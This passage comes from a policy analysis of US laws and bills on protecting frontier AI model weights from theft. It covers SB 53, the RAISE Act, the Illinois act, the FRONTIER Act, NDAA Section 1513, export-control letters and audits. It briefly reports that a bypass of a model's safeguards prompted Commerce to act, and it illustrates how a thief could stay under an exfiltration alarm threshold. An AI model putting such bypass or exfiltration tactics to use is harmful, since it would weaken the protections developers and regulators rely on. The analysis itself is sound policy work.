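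The broader reading makes more sense. Weights need protection against copying unless anyone can download them, and SB 53 directs courts to interpret it liberally. It also lists the "storage" of a model among the activities that can create catastrophic risk, and a developer stores a closed model's weights for as long as it sells access. But until a court or the legislature settles the question, a developer that wants to do less can argue for the narrower reading.

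SB 53 has other gaps that do not depend on this word. The security provision does not cover an intruder who uses a model without moving its weights. The contractors who used Mythos with an improperly obtained key in April 2026, for example, neither transferred nor modified any weights. The provision also omits research methods, training data, buildings, hardware and power. A technician who carries a drive of weights out of a data centre makes an unauthorised transfer, but the law requires only a description of "cybersecurity practices", so a developer could describe its software controls and leave out physical security such as guards and doors. Cloud companies that only host another company's model have no duties under SB 53.

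Early checkpoints may also fall outside the law. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10²⁶ operations, but SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than that amount. Read literally, that definition would exclude weights saved before day 50 of a 100-day run that uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations at a steady rate.

Two other required topics could fill some of these gaps: how the developer approaches national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", and how it reduces risks when tests reveal a dangerous capability. Once NIST finishes its overlays or RAND its SL3 standard, developers may have to explain how they use them. But a company could truthfully write that it considered a standard and adopted only part of it.

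Under SB 53, the developer must review its framework every year and can change it at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, which no official has to approve. A company that finds two-person approval too slow could drop it on 1 March and tell the public on 31 March without violating the statute.

### New York and Illinois

New York started with a stricter rule. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, it required a protocol with "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections", according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). This wording is close to SB 1047's and would have given the state grounds to challenge a weak plan as unreasonable. The first version also covered smaller models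 that a developer had spent at least $5 million distilling from a frontier model.

On 27 March 2026, Hochul signed changes she had negotiated with legislators, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the whole article and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It omits the reasonableness standard and the rule on distilled models, and its security provision is the same as California's, including the word "unreleased".

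New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, whereas California requires only a description of their approach. A vague promise of strong security would probably not satisfy New York's requirement. But a detailed plan can still be weak. For example, a developer could write three pages that cover only passwords and software updates.

New York has also created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules to implement the act. The office could specify, for instance, that a detailed plan has to name the attackers it is meant to stop. It probably could not require developers to stop them, because the act contains no such duty. The department has broader powers over banks and insurers, and its 2017 cybersecurity regulation requires them to use specific controls, including multi-factor authentication and yearly penetration tests.

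The act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. If "unreleased" had its narrower meaning, a Californian developer might have almost nothing that New York law required it to protect, because its models would mostly come under the act when they went on sale in New York, and the security provision would stop applying to them at that point. Companies that only host or use other developers' models are exempt, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

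In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to use this template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers do not have to publish and follow a framework until 1 January 2028. The security provision is again the same as California's. Illinois adds a yearly outside audit of whether the developer obeyed the act and its own framework, but the audit does not assess whether the framework is good enough.

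Illinois also lets a developer comply by following a federal law or guidance document that state officials have designated. The document must meet conditions on incident reporting, audits and the handling of catastrophic risk, but none of them mentions weight security. Officials could therefore designate a federal document with weaker security requirements than the state's own act.

Neither New York nor Illinois sets its own security standard. The closest thing to a minimum in all three states is the definition of a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A framework with no security practices would probably not meet that definition, but one that called only for SL1, RAND's lowest security level, might. The California and New York legislatures also wrote that safety depends partly on developers taking "due care", but only in the introductory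 findings, which are not binding.

### Company policies as binding promises

The 2025 voluntary policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind show how much a state could enforce. All three predate SB 53, and a company can keep such a policy separate from the framework it publishes to comply with the law. This example assumes that each company used its 2025 security wording as its framework and employed the bribed engineer.

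Google DeepMind's policy called for SL2 security for models that could help with mass-casualty weapons. SL2 is not meant to stop insiders, so if the stolen model was one of these, the theft would not have broken the company's promise. A state would have little to enforce anyway, because the policy only recommended its security levels.

At Anthropic, the theft would fall under the exclusion for "sophisticated" insiders because the engineer had approved access to the weights. At OpenAI, the High tier named no attackers, so a state would have to find a specific control that the company had promised but failed to provide.

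The theft alone would not clearly prove a violation at any of the three companies. A plan is much easier to judge when it names the attackers it is meant to stop, but the company can then leave out the people best placed to steal the weights.

SB 53 allows a developer to choose weak security but prohibits it from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. The prohibition covers blog posts and interviews as well as the published framework, so a company with weak security may not knowingly advertise it as strong. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

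### Is disclosure enough?

The main argument for this kind of law is that it makes existing promises enforceable with little added burden. The California legislature found that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. A company that ignored its own security policy before 2026 risked embarrassment, but doing so now breaks the law in California. Employees there who notice a violation can cite the company's written commitment and are legally protected when they report it.

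The approach is also flexible, because SB 53 lets a developer try an experimental control, replace it if it fails and explain the change afterwards. When Anthropic began to cap outgoing data in 2025, it called the measure experimental, and a legislature could hardly have specified the right cap. Legislators can also learn from published plans what companies consider feasible, which would help them write a stricter law later. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, supporters saw the law as a first step, while critics thought even these requirements could be too burdensome.

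The objection is that a weak plan is lawful as long as the developer follows it. A stronger plan can even carry more legal risk. Suppose one company promises that a second person will approve every access to the weights, and misses one approval in 10,000. Another promises "appropriate access controls" and lets engineers approve their own requests. The first company has broken the law and the second may not have, although the first company's weights are much harder to steal. Penalties depend on the severity of the violation, so the first company is unlikely to face a large one for a single missed approval, but its lawyers would still have a reason to suggest the second company's wording.

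Publishing security plans might discourage vague ones if readers punished developers for them. Customers have little reason to do so, because their service continues even if a foreign spy agency copies the weights. Developers may also remove details that would help an attacker, so outsiders cannot always tell whether a plan was vague to begin with or had its details removed.

The objection is right that these laws do not require a company to promise more security, though they do make it harder for the company to neglect its promises or abandon them quietly. A modest improvement would be to require every plan to state which attackers it should stop, how reliably, and which copies of the weights it covers. The EU's Code already requires signatories to define the attackers in their Security Goal. Developers could still choose their own methods, and readers could compare companies on the same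 scale. However, unless the law set a minimum, a company could choose to stop only amateurs.

### The FRONTIER Act and a federal minimum

A bill in Congress could supply that minimum. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. By early September it had got no further than referral to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

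The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would sort developers into three tiers, each with the duties of the tiers below it:

| Tier | Who is in it | What it means for security |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | No published security plan |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | A published framework that covers the security of weights |
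| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Outside assessment of whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

Representative Scott Franklin, another sponsor, described the targets as "the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The tests would cover a company with a huge research budget and modest sales, but SB 53 does not. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion and had no sales would still not have to publish a security plan.

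The FRONTIER Act covers "nonpublic model weights" instead of "unreleased" ones. This removes most of the doubt about whether it covers closed models on sale, because their weights are not public. Like the state laws, the bill does not specify what kind of attacker the security must stop or mention the buildings that hold the weights.

The most important difference is that a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks. The Under Secretary would have to issue them within 180 days and review them every year. They would have to address every required topic, including the security of weights. The Romney bill of 2024 had neither requirement for its security standards.

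| Law | When developers must have a framework | Weights covered | Who can add requirements for security plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Since January 2026 | "Unreleased" | The legislature |
| RAISE Act (New York) | From 1 January 2027 | "Unreleased" | A state office, mainly on detail and reporting |
| Safety Measures Act (Illinois) | From 1 January 2028 | "Unreleased" | The legislature |
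| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | One year after enactment | "Nonpublic" | The Under Secretary, who must set minimum requirements |

It is unclear how much these minimum requirements could demand. They could specify what a framework has to discuss or how good the security has to be. A cautious official might require only a paragraph on each topic, while an ambitious one might require every plan to protect against crime syndicates and insiders. A developer facing the stricter rule could argue in court that Congress had authorised only the milder one.

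The bill also leaves a gap in enforcement. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* states that frameworks must conform to the minimum requirements, but the section of the bill that requires frameworks does not mention them. That section's penalties apply to violations of the section itself. A court might read the provisions together, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by adding one sentence.

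The forum post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill relies on an Under Secretary for most of its implementation but creates the position in a single line of its definitions. If the new office missed its deadline, developers would still have to publish frameworks after a year, but there would be no minimum for them to meet.

For very large developers, the outside assessors would judge whether safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". This comes closest to a test of substance, but it compares a model's total benefits with its total risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model will bring $50 billion in benefits and that the developer's security leaves a 5 per cent chance of a theft that would do $200 billion of damage. The expected loss is $10 billion, far less than the benefits, so the safeguards pass. A further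 control that cost $100 million and halved the chance of theft would cut the expected loss by $5 billion, but the developer could pass without it. Judge Hand's formula, which compares the cost of each precaution with the expected loss it would prevent, would require the control. Developers would have to respond to the assessors' recommendations, but the bill sets no penalty simply for failing the test.

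The government could require specific security measures only in an emergency. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict its development or use until the developer had particular safeguards in place. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The Secretary could use this power to make a developer secure an unusually dangerous model, but a mediocre security plan alone would not justify an order.

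### What would happen to the state laws

The sponsors want one national standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026). That argument is weak for security plans, because the three states' laws use the same sentence about weights. It is stronger for audits and incident reports, where those laws differ.

According to Trahan's summary, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The summary describes SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act as the kind of laws the override targets. But all three already exist, so the word "new" could be read as leaving them in force. The forum post interprets the override as a ban on passing new state laws.

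The security of weights is not on the list either. The override would probably block a new state law that required developers to publish a security plan, because publishing one is a transparency duty. It might allow a state law that required developers to protect weights from crime syndicates without publishing anything. The override could then end up blocking the mildest kind of state security law while leaving states free to pass the strictest kind.

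Timing could create another gap, because federal frameworks would not be due until a year after enactment. If the override took effect immediately and applied to existing laws, developers in California would have no legal duty to follow their security plans during that year.

The effect on security of replacing the state laws with a federal minimum would depend on what the Under Secretary requires. No state sets a minimum level of security, so even a federal rule at SL2 would be stricter on paper than the state laws. If the federal minimum covered only the contents of the security plan, the country would lose New York's requirement for detail and its rule-making office and gain little protection against theft. Congress could avoid that risk by keeping the state laws in force until a federal minimum for security itself takes effect.

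## Security terms in US defence contracts and export controls

A government can demand security for model weights without a general law covering the whole AI industry. It can refuse to buy from developers that protect their weights badly, and it can refuse to license a model's export unless the recipient keeps it safe. But a purchasing condition binds only companies that want the contract, and an export condition applies only when something crosses a border or reaches a foreign person.

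### What Section 1513 covers

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) takes the first approach. It is part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law, and took effect on 18 December 2025. It directs the Secretary of Defense to write a framework of cyber and physical security practices for the AI the Pentagon acquires, and then to require contractors to follow it. Unlike the Romney bill of 2024, it creates no duty for developers that do not work for the Pentagon.

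Section 1513 is broader than the state laws for the companies it applies to. It covers weights, source code, training methods, training data and the software used to evaluate a model. It binds any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts the AI under an agreement with the Pentagon, so a cloud company that holds another developer's weights has duties of its own. The framework must also address counterfeit parts and poisoned training data.

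It is less clear which copies of the weights Section 1513 covers. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that eight technology companies agreed in May 2026 to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. The same weights may also run in ordinary data centres that serve the public. Section 1513 includes "all associated components" of a system the Pentagon acquires, which supports covering every copy. But it also calls for requirements "narrowly tailored" to the technology and the task, and a contractor could cite those words to argue that only the military copy is covered.

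The narrow reading offers some protection against tampering, since altering a public copy of a model does not alter the copy on a classified network. It offers almost none against theft, because a spy would take the weights from the less protected site. On either reading, a model that a developer uses only for its own research stays outside the framework until the Pentagon acquires it.

Security must be proportional to the national security or foreign policy risks that would arise if someone stole or tampered with the technology. This standard is based on harm to the country rather than the contractor's own loss, which corrects the main weakness of leaving security to the market.

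Section 1513 requires the framework to cover insider threats, but only in connection with the Pentagon's own workforce, which leaves out the bribed engineer, who works for the developer. The list of required topics is not exhaustive and also includes theft, so the Pentagon may write rules for contractors' employees even though Congress did not expressly tell it to.

### The strictest tier and the cost of delay

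The framework must prioritize the most capable AI systems, which attackers are likely to want most. Its strictest requirements must give these systems protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". National security systems are legally defined as computer systems that the government or its contractors use for intelligence work, military command, weapons or classified information. This requirement is stronger than any in the state laws, because the obvious attackers of such systems are foreign intelligence services.

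The benchmark is still loose. Section 1513 requires protection against the threat actors "described in subparagraph (A)", but that subparagraph describes only the AI systems they want, not their skills or resources. National security systems also range from those that hold top secret files in shielded rooms to unclassified ones that are essential to a military mission. The Pentagon could therefore set the top tier near SL3 or near SL5 and defend either choice as "similar".

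Like the SL5 draft, a strictest tier that covered every copy of a model's weights would leave no way to serve the public, so some contractors would have to choose between the Pentagon and their public customers. The Pentagon would probably avoid forcing that choice by applying the tier only to copies on its own networks, which would leave the other copies exposed.

Congress also wanted any extra requirements for the top tier to suit all of the Pentagon's software where feasible, with special components for highly capable AI. Many of the measures specific to protecting weights, such as a cap on outgoing data, would have to go into those components, because officials would have no reason to require them for ordinary software.

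Before imposing requirements, the Pentagon must weigh the security benefits against slower AI development and deployment. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, contrast this with a 9 January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used the phrase "speed wins" and ranked the risks of moving too slowly above those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what its makers intend. Basumallik and colleagues see the memo as a preview of how the Pentagon will strike the balance.

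They are probably right about the mood, but the memo's sentence is about faulty AI, not stolen AI. Theft also affects speed, because it gives a rival the results of years of work at once. Section 1513 lets officials count that loss, because it requires them to consider the effect on American technological leadership as well as the delay. An official who took the race with China seriously could use the same clause to justify strict security.

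### CMMC, the scheme the framework has to build on

Section 1513 instructs the Pentagon to build the framework on existing schemes as far as possible. It names the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which defence contractors show that they protect sensitive government information. The Pentagon would then write the requirements into its procurement regulation, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, or take similar action. CMMC has three levels:

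| Level | What it protects | Requirements | Who assesses the contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic information about a federal contract that is not for release | 15 basic practices | The contractor |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information, such as technical drawings | 110 requirements from NIST's SP 800-171 | The contractor or an accredited outside firm, depending on the contract |
| 3 | The same kind of information, where skilled and well-funded attackers are likely to want it | 24 further requirements from SP 800-172 | The Defense Department |

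The CMMC levels protect information that the government supplies or that a contractor produces for it. The weights of a commercial model, which a developer trained with its own money for general sale, would usually fall into neither category. To secure them, the Pentagon would have to extend the scheme to weights explicitly and add controls that the existing levels lack, because adding "CMMC Level 2" to a contract would not be enough.

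The scheme is also under review. The second phase of CMMC, due on 10 November 2026, would have made outside certification much more common (SecurityInfoWatch, *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program*, 2026). In July the Pentagon suspended that phase and began a 60-day review, but kept the self-assessments (Wakeman, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*, 2026). The suspension followed concerns about the burden on small contractors (Singsit, *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors*, 2026). By late October the review's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to fix the scheme (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026).

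An outside assessment may be a serious expense for a machine shop with 20 employees, but that concern hardly applies to frontier developers, which spend billions of dollars on computing. The Pentagon could relax the rule for small suppliers and still require outside certification from anyone who holds the weights of a frontier model. Until it requires that certification, the scheme it must extend under Section 1513 relies largely on contractors' self-assessments.

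### Progress on the framework

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. It only required the Pentagon to update the congressional defence committees within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. After that date, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Binders won't stop bullets*, said the open question was what the framework would do. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a framework by early December. The update did not have to be public, so the Pentagon may have told the committees more.

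Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that CMMC began with a provision in the defence act for fiscal 2020 and took years to finish. Congress passed that act in December 2019, and CMMC requirements began to appear in contracts in November 2025. If the AI framework took as long, contractors would first have to follow it in late 2031.

Congress could use the fiscal 2027 defence act to set a deadline for the 2026 security framework. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the act (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). A House subcommittee's draft would create a programme for reporting AI incidents inside the Pentagon and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly (House Armed Services Committee, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*).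 The draft's summary mentions no deadline for the security framework. The draft also has a Section 1513, but it covers autonomous weapons.

In June, a proposed amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) called for strategies to protect the weights of advanced AI and a study of whether the Pentagon should run a central, highly secure project to develop artificial general intelligence. The 8 December text of the U.S. Congress' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a pilot programme for tools that automatically check the security of data in AI systems. Such tools could help a developer find forgotten copies of its weights, but the pilot places no requirement on contractors.

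### How much a contract can demand

Even with a finished framework, the Pentagon could require only as much security as its business is worth to developers. In 2025 it announced contracts with four frontier developers, each worth up to $200 million. If the strictest tier cost a developer $500 million a year, a hypothetical figure, a company that wanted only the revenue would turn the contract down and keep selling to other customers. A developer might accept for other reasons, such as prestige or the hope of larger orders, but the government could not count on that.

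Relations with a supplier can also break down for reasons unrelated to security. Vincent reports that the Pentagon left Anthropic out of the May 2026 agreements after a dispute over how the military could use Claude. If Anthropic has no contract with the Pentagon, Section 1513 does not bind it, however valuable its weights are to foreign spies, whereas a general law would apply with or without a contract.

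Contract terms are likely to work better on cloud companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the eight companies in the May agreements, and they also host other developers' models. If the Pentagon's terms led them to vet technicians more carefully or rebuild management networks across all their sites, developers that never sell to the military would benefit too. Crowell & Moring expects the contract rules to influence security standards well beyond defence. That depends on whether the cloud companies find it cheaper to run one secure system for everyone than a separate one for the Pentagon. They already run separate clouds for classified work.

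Congress could also use contracts to learn how developers secure their models. A Senate bill from Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would require AI contractors with deals worth $100 million or more to tell the Pentagon about their security measures and who has access to their model weights. The bill's guidance would be voluntary, so a contractor that accurately reported a weak control would not have to fix it.

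### Guidance from the National Security Agency

The NSA spies on foreign governments and helps defend American systems, so it knows how state attackers work. Two bills would have it share that knowledge with developers. Representative Darin LaHood and three colleagues from both parties introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), H.R. 3919, and Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), S. 3202.

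| | H.R. 3919, June 2025 | S. 3202, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Theft by states and other highly resourced attackers | Theft or sabotage by the same attackers |
| Contents | An "AI Security Playbook" on weak points in data centres and at developers, and on ways to detect and stop attacks | Guidance on protecting weights, vetting staff, controlling network access and countering espionage |
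| Government's role | Which levels of security would need substantial government involvement, and how a secure government project might work | Not covered |
| Final report to Congress | 270 days after enactment | 365 days after enactment |

Both bills cover AI that would pose a grave threat to national security if stolen, and let the NSA decide which AI that is. Their definition of theft includes the "exploitation of public interfaces", so the NSA could also advise on distillation. Both call for a public version of the guidance and allow a classified annex. S. 3202 adds classified briefings, where service providers could learn about specific attack methods that the NSA would not publish.

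Neither bill would require a developer to follow the advice. H.R. 3919 states that its clause on government involvement does not authorize regulation.

Both bills went to the intelligence committees, and Congress then included much of the same task in the fiscal 2026 defence act. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, explains that Section 6601 of the act directs the NSA's AI Security Center to develop guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) describes the duty similarly. The separate bills are therefore largely redundant, apart from details such as H.R. 3919's study of a government project, and they will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them.

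Voluntary guidance can still acquire legal force. The Pentagon could copy it into the Section 1513 framework. A developer in California may have to explain in its published plan how it takes the guidance into account, because SB 53 requires the plan to address national standards. A court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care could ask why it ignored the NSA's advice. For a company without its own intelligence sources, the guidance may also be the only authoritative account of what a foreign intelligence service would try.

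### The Diffusion rule and weights stored abroad

Export controls can include security conditions too. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion rule. It limited how many advanced AI chips each country could buy and required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The licence requirement did not apply to open-weight models, or to closed models less powerful than the best open one.

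Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 close partners could store such weights in many other countries without a licence if the storage site met security standards. These standards came from the rule's conditions for supplying large numbers of American chips to foreign data centres. The cybersecurity baseline was FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for its own cloud suppliers.

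The rule set a specific security standard and gave companies a strong incentive to meet it, because those that fell short would have needed a licence. But the duty depended on where the weights were stored, even though an attacker working over the internet could target a copy in either place. A developer would have had to protect weights in a Dubai data centre to a federal standard, while the same weights could sit on a badly protected server in Virginia without breaching the rule.

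Nobody ever had to comply with the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Commerce argued that the rule would stifle American innovation, burden companies with new requirements and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Those objections apply much more to the limits on chips and the ranking of countries than to the security standards for weights, which Commerce could have kept while dropping the rest.

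### The June 2026 letters to Anthropic

An "is-informed" letter from Commerce led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. Commerce can use such a letter to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export, without first publishing a rule or asking for public comments. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) calls the June letter the first direct use of US export controls on AI model weights. The earlier Diffusion rule also covered model weights, but Commerce did not enforce it.

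According to Mills, Commerce acted after learning of a way to bypass the models' safeguards, which could have given users unrestricted help in finding and exploiting software flaws. The licence requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, because American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign person as an export even if the technology stays in the country.

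On 26 June Commerce let about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 but kept the restriction on Fable 5. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 the next day.

The two models have identical weights. For four days, Commerce allowed selected organisations to use those weights with fewer filters while still restricting the more heavily filtered version that Anthropic sold to the public. This makes sense as a way to control who uses a dangerous ability, but not as a rule on guarding the weights.

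Nothing in Mills' account suggests that the letters required Anthropic to encrypt the weights, limit outgoing data or get a second person's approval for access. The ban on foreign employees reduced the number of possible insiders, but nationality is a crude test of trustworthiness. If the bribed engineer were an American citizen, the letter would not have changed the engineer's access. A foreign intelligence service stealing the weights would also ignore the licence requirement. At most, the letter would give prosecutors another charge against someone caught carrying the weights abroad.

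Commerce can attach conditions to an export licence, so it could have allowed foreign access only if the weights stayed in facilities able to prevent theft by crime syndicates and insiders. Mills writes that Commerce reversed course once it had negotiated safeguards with the company. Because a way around the models' filters had prompted Commerce to act, the safeguards were probably meant to prevent misuse by customers rather than theft.

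A condition of this kind would be far more powerful than a Pentagon contract. Almost every leading developer has foreign customers and foreign staff, so few could realistically refuse it. A letter takes effect immediately, but it binds only the company that receives it, so rivals with equally valuable weights would have no such duty. It also need not be public, so outsiders might not know what the government had demanded. A published rule would take longer to produce but would be a better way to impose a lasting standard.

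### Two executive orders

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing the most powerful models, generally those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The companies had to report who possessed the model weights and what physical and cyber measures protected them. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule to collect these reports every quarter, but it had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

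The order set no level of protection, so a company could have complied by reporting poor security accurately. But a report to the government can be franker than a plan on a public website, because the company does not have to remove details that would help a thief. With several years of such reports, officials would have known which controls developers used. That information would be useful now in drafting the Section 1513 framework.

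On 2 June 2026, ten days before the first letter to Anthropic, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on AI innovation and security. By Mills' account, it sets up a classified process to measure how well frontier models can carry out cyberattacks and decide which models the government's framework covers. It also creates a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws and provides for trusted partners to get secure early access to new models. Participation is voluntary, and by its own terms the order cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing.

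None of these measures requires a developer to protect its weights from theft. The closest is secure early access, which might include rules for how a partner handles an unreleased model. Those rules would matter much more if the partner received a copy of the weights than if it only sent questions to the developer's servers. The classified tests could also show which models a thief would most want, but the order, as Mills describes it, does not set any security requirements based on the results.

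The framework that followed the order might contain more, but the administration had not released it by mid-October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). It was unclear even which models the framework covered and who was allowed to see it. Conner's title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. If developers do treat the government's consent as necessary before a release, officials could insist on better security without a statute. But while the terms stay secret, a customer or state regulator cannot know whether the framework requires any protection of the weights, or whether a developer has agreed to it.

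## Checking compliance: audits, incident reports and penalties

Some secrecy is unavoidable when a government checks how well a company protects its weights. A published description of the defences helps customers and legislators judge them, but it also helps a thief plan. Suppose a developer's alarm goes off when an account sends out more than 500 megabytes in a day. A thief who knows that limit can take 499 megabytes a day and copy a model compressed to 125 gigabytes in about 250 days without setting off the alarm.

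Some details are less sensitive. Cryptographers try to design systems that stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about them except the key, and some protections for weights come close to this. For example, a rule that two people must approve every copy works almost as well when attackers know about it. A developer can therefore publish the kinds of control it uses and the attackers it plans for, while withholding alarm thresholds, locations and unrepaired flaws. But a regulator needs some of the withheld details to judge whether the controls work.

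A developer's record of reported thefts is also a poor guide to its security. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer that has reported no thefts may have excellent defences or poor monitoring. Regulators therefore have to examine the defences themselves.

### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own statement | What the company claims, which the state can punish if it is false | Faults that the company hides or does not know about |
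| Certification to a general standard | That an outside firm found security well managed in the systems it examined | Systems outside the certificate's scope; whether the defences would stop a particular attacker |
| Document audit | Whether staff followed the written rules | Copies and ways in that never appear in the records |
| Penetration test | That a particular way in exists | Ways in that the testers lacked the time, skill or permission to try |
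| Continuous access for an outside assessor | How the controls work on ordinary days, including exceptions | Attack methods that the assessor does not know |
| Inspection by a security agency | Whether the defences withstand methods known only from secret intelligence | Changes made after the inspectors leave |

The company usually chooses what a certificate covers, so a certificate for its customer-facing service may leave out the research cluster, which holds copies of the same weights.

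A document audit is more likely to find violations when the auditor checks more records. Suppose staff approved 10,000 requests for access to weights in a year and 1 per cent lacked the required second approval. An auditor who checks 25 at random has a 22 per cent chance (1 − 0.99²⁵) of finding at least one faulty approval. Checking 300 raises the chance to about 95 per cent. Software could check all 10,000, but it would still miss anyone who had bypassed the approval system.

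Failed break-ins during testing are weak evidence of good security. A defence that stops 90 per cent of attempts has a 59 per cent chance of withstanding five independent attempts, and one that stops 99 per cent has a 95 per cent chance, so five failed attempts do little to distinguish them. To be 95 per cent confident that a defence stops at least 99 per cent of attempts, a regulator would need to see 299 failed attempts in a row. Testers are also much weaker than the strongest attackers. A few people working for several weeks cannot imitate an OC5 operation, the highest grade on RAND's scale.

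An assessor with continuous access could have noticed the alert that the bribed engineer's employer ignored, perhaps while the engineer was still copying the weights. A yearly auditor might have found the alert months after the theft. But an assessor who works alongside staff for years may lose independence, and the assessor's account gives attackers another target.

A security agency may also learn of a theft before the developer does, by intercepting a foreign intelligence service's conversations about the stolen model. Precedents for government tests of private security include mock attacks on nuclear plants and the Pentagon's own assessments at the top level of CMMC, its cybersecurity scheme for contractors.

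Neither the state laws nor the FRONTIER Act would create a programme of such tests for weights. An agency that also spies abroad may prefer to keep a newly found flaw secret and use it, and a developer might not trust the agency with access to its systems. But legislators who want protection against the most capable nation-states will probably need testers who know how those nation-states operate.

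### Audits and redactions

Illinois is the first US state to require large AI developers to hire outside auditors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California's SB 53 has no such requirement, and New York dropped a proposed audit requirement while drafting the RAISE Act, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains.

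All these laws let developers remove sensitive details from what they publish. They differ mainly in whether anyone outside the company sees the full version.

| Law | Regular outside check | Who can see what the developer removes |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | None | Nobody outside by right; the developer must keep it for five years |
| RAISE Act (New York) | None | The same, unless the state office requires more |
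| Safety Measures Act (Illinois) | Yearly, from 2028, on whether the developer followed the rules and its own framework | The auditor |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill), large developers | Yearly, on whether the developer followed its framework | The auditor and, for most documents, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Also at least every six months, on whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | Also the licensed assessor |
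| Code of Practice (EU) | No yearly audit of compliance | The AI Office, except where national security law prevents it |

In Illinois, even the state receives the audit report with redactions. The General Assembly exempted any unredacted copy officials hold from public records requests, but gave them no right to obtain one. A developer could therefore remove the description of a serious weakness, citing its cybersecurity, and officials would see only that something was missing and why. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have gone further by letting the Attorney General see the full report on request.

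The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, is inconsistent about whether the Under Secretary receives the full audit report. One clause requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions, which should include the audit report. Under other clauses, the Under Secretary receives only a redacted version. The sponsors could fix this by giving the Under Secretary the full report through a secure channel.

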